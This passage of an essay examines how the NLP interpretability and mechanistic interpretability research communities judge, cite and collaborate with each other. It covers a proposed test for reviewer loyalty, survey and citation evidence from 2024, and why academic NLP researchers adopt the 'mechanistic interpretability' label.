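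$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_{NN} - r_{NM}) + (r_{MM} - r_{MN})\right]$$

Suppose NLP reviewers give the paper 6 under an NLP byline and 5 under an MI byline, while MI reviewers give it 6.5 under an MI byline and 6 under an NLP one. The differences are 1 and 0.5, so $L$ is their average, 0.75. If all reviewers instead added a point for a famous MI company, the differences would be −1 and 1 and $L$ would be zero, so respect for prestige that both groups share does not count as loyalty.

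The test would need many reviewers because their verdicts vary so much. If a favorable byline raised the acceptance rate from 25% to 35%, researchers would need about 330 independent verdicts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also need papers that reviewers don't recognize, which are hard to find in a small field where most work appears online first.

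A large $L$ would show that names affect verdicts, but not which group does better research. Nor would a value near zero show that the reviewers are competent. The test would also miss most of what Travis and Collins described, because reviewers can recognize a paper's school of thought from its circuits and SAE features, whatever names are on it. To study that, researchers could describe the same experiment in different vocabularies, for example by calling the same vector a "probe direction" in one version and a "feature" in another.

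### Contact between the groups

The groups have had more contact since 2023. That year, Belinkov publicly invited MI researchers to submit to ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP, writing that shared conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about approaches. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, BlackboxNLP then invited MI researchers to join a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where participants discussed the groups' separate venues. Longtime NLP interpretability researchers have also spoken at MI meetings, including a 2023 workshop at MIT and the 2024 workshop at ICML.

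Researchers from both groups have also written papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has Atticus Geiger, Mor Geva and David Bau among its authors, along with Nanda and Max Tegmark. BlackboxNLP based its 2025 competition on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but few teams entered. These examples show that prominent researchers work together, but they are weaker evidence about whether a typical member of one group reads the other's work.

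Saphra and Wiegreffe write that NLP interpretability researchers still use linguistics and automata theory (the mathematical study of simple abstract machines) more often than MI researchers do, although interest in both is growing in MI. A researcher without this background may have trouble judging papers that depend on it.

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) provide the best figures on the influence of interpretability research within NLP in *From Insights to Actions*. They collected the papers published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, including 477 on interpretability and analysis, and added the papers that these cited or that cited them, 185,384 in total. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, though the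 classifier used to assign papers to subfields was imperfect.

These figures don't show how often the two groups cite each other. Mosbach and colleagues didn't separate the groups, and their initial set of papers left out BlackboxNLP, the general machine learning conferences, the forums and Anthropic's website, where much MI work appeared. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Some respondents mentioned MI papers and blog posts. The discussion of influential work includes Elhage and colleagues' idea of the residual stream and Wang and colleagues' circuit. So by 2024, at least some NLP researchers had taken up ideas from MI.

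Almost all respondents to the survey (133 of 138) considered interpretability research important, but those who worked on it rated its effect on progress in NLP lower than the others did, the opposite of what loyalty alone would produce. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that people in the field know the average paper better, while outsiders mostly see the famous ones.

A similar difference could distort how the two groups judge each other. An NLP researcher may know MI mainly through papers that caused arguments on social media, while an MI researcher may know academic work mainly through discredited uses of attention maps. Each would then compare the average paper in their own field with an unusual sample from the other.

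The survey has limits. The researchers recruited volunteers partly through their own networks, 41.3% of the respondents were PhD students, and only five were full professors. One of the researchers, Geva, works on interpretability herself. About a tenth of the answers on what the field lacks mentioned agreement on reliable methods. Without such agreement, researchers who use different methods have few shared standards for judging each other's work.

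### Why NLP researchers adopted the MI label

Many academic NLP researchers now describe their own work as mechanistic interpretability (MI). Saphra and Wiegreffe point to reasons for this other than a belief that MI research is better. One is the term's appeal to prospective students. They quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who observed in 2024 that people who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about "mechanistic interpretability". A professor who wants to attract these students has a reason to use the term.

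Funding also gives researchers a reason to call their work mechanistic interpretability (MI). Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, have given millions of dollars in grants for MI research. Student societies at elite universities also host free meals where people discuss MI and the risks of AI, which brings in more newcomers who know the field by that name. A researcher who values a good probing study as much as a good circuit study can still put "mechanistic" in the title of a grant proposal.

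Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence for these incentives is suggestive but thin. They cite grant programs and a remark by one professor, but no figures on whether the label helps applicants. Incentives also don't rule out sincere admiration. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the early discoveries about induction heads excited NLP researchers, and that the circuits approach has inspired some of their work.

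Checking what else changed when researchers adopted the label would reveal more about why they adopted it. If a laboratory still uses the same methods and cites the same literature, funding and student demand more likely explain the change. If it has started tracing circuits and building on MI papers, it has probably found something useful in that work. A fall in funding would provide another test. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some of the money could disappear if the alignment community turns away from MI. If NLP researchers then dropped the label but kept tracing circuits, that would show they valued the method itself.
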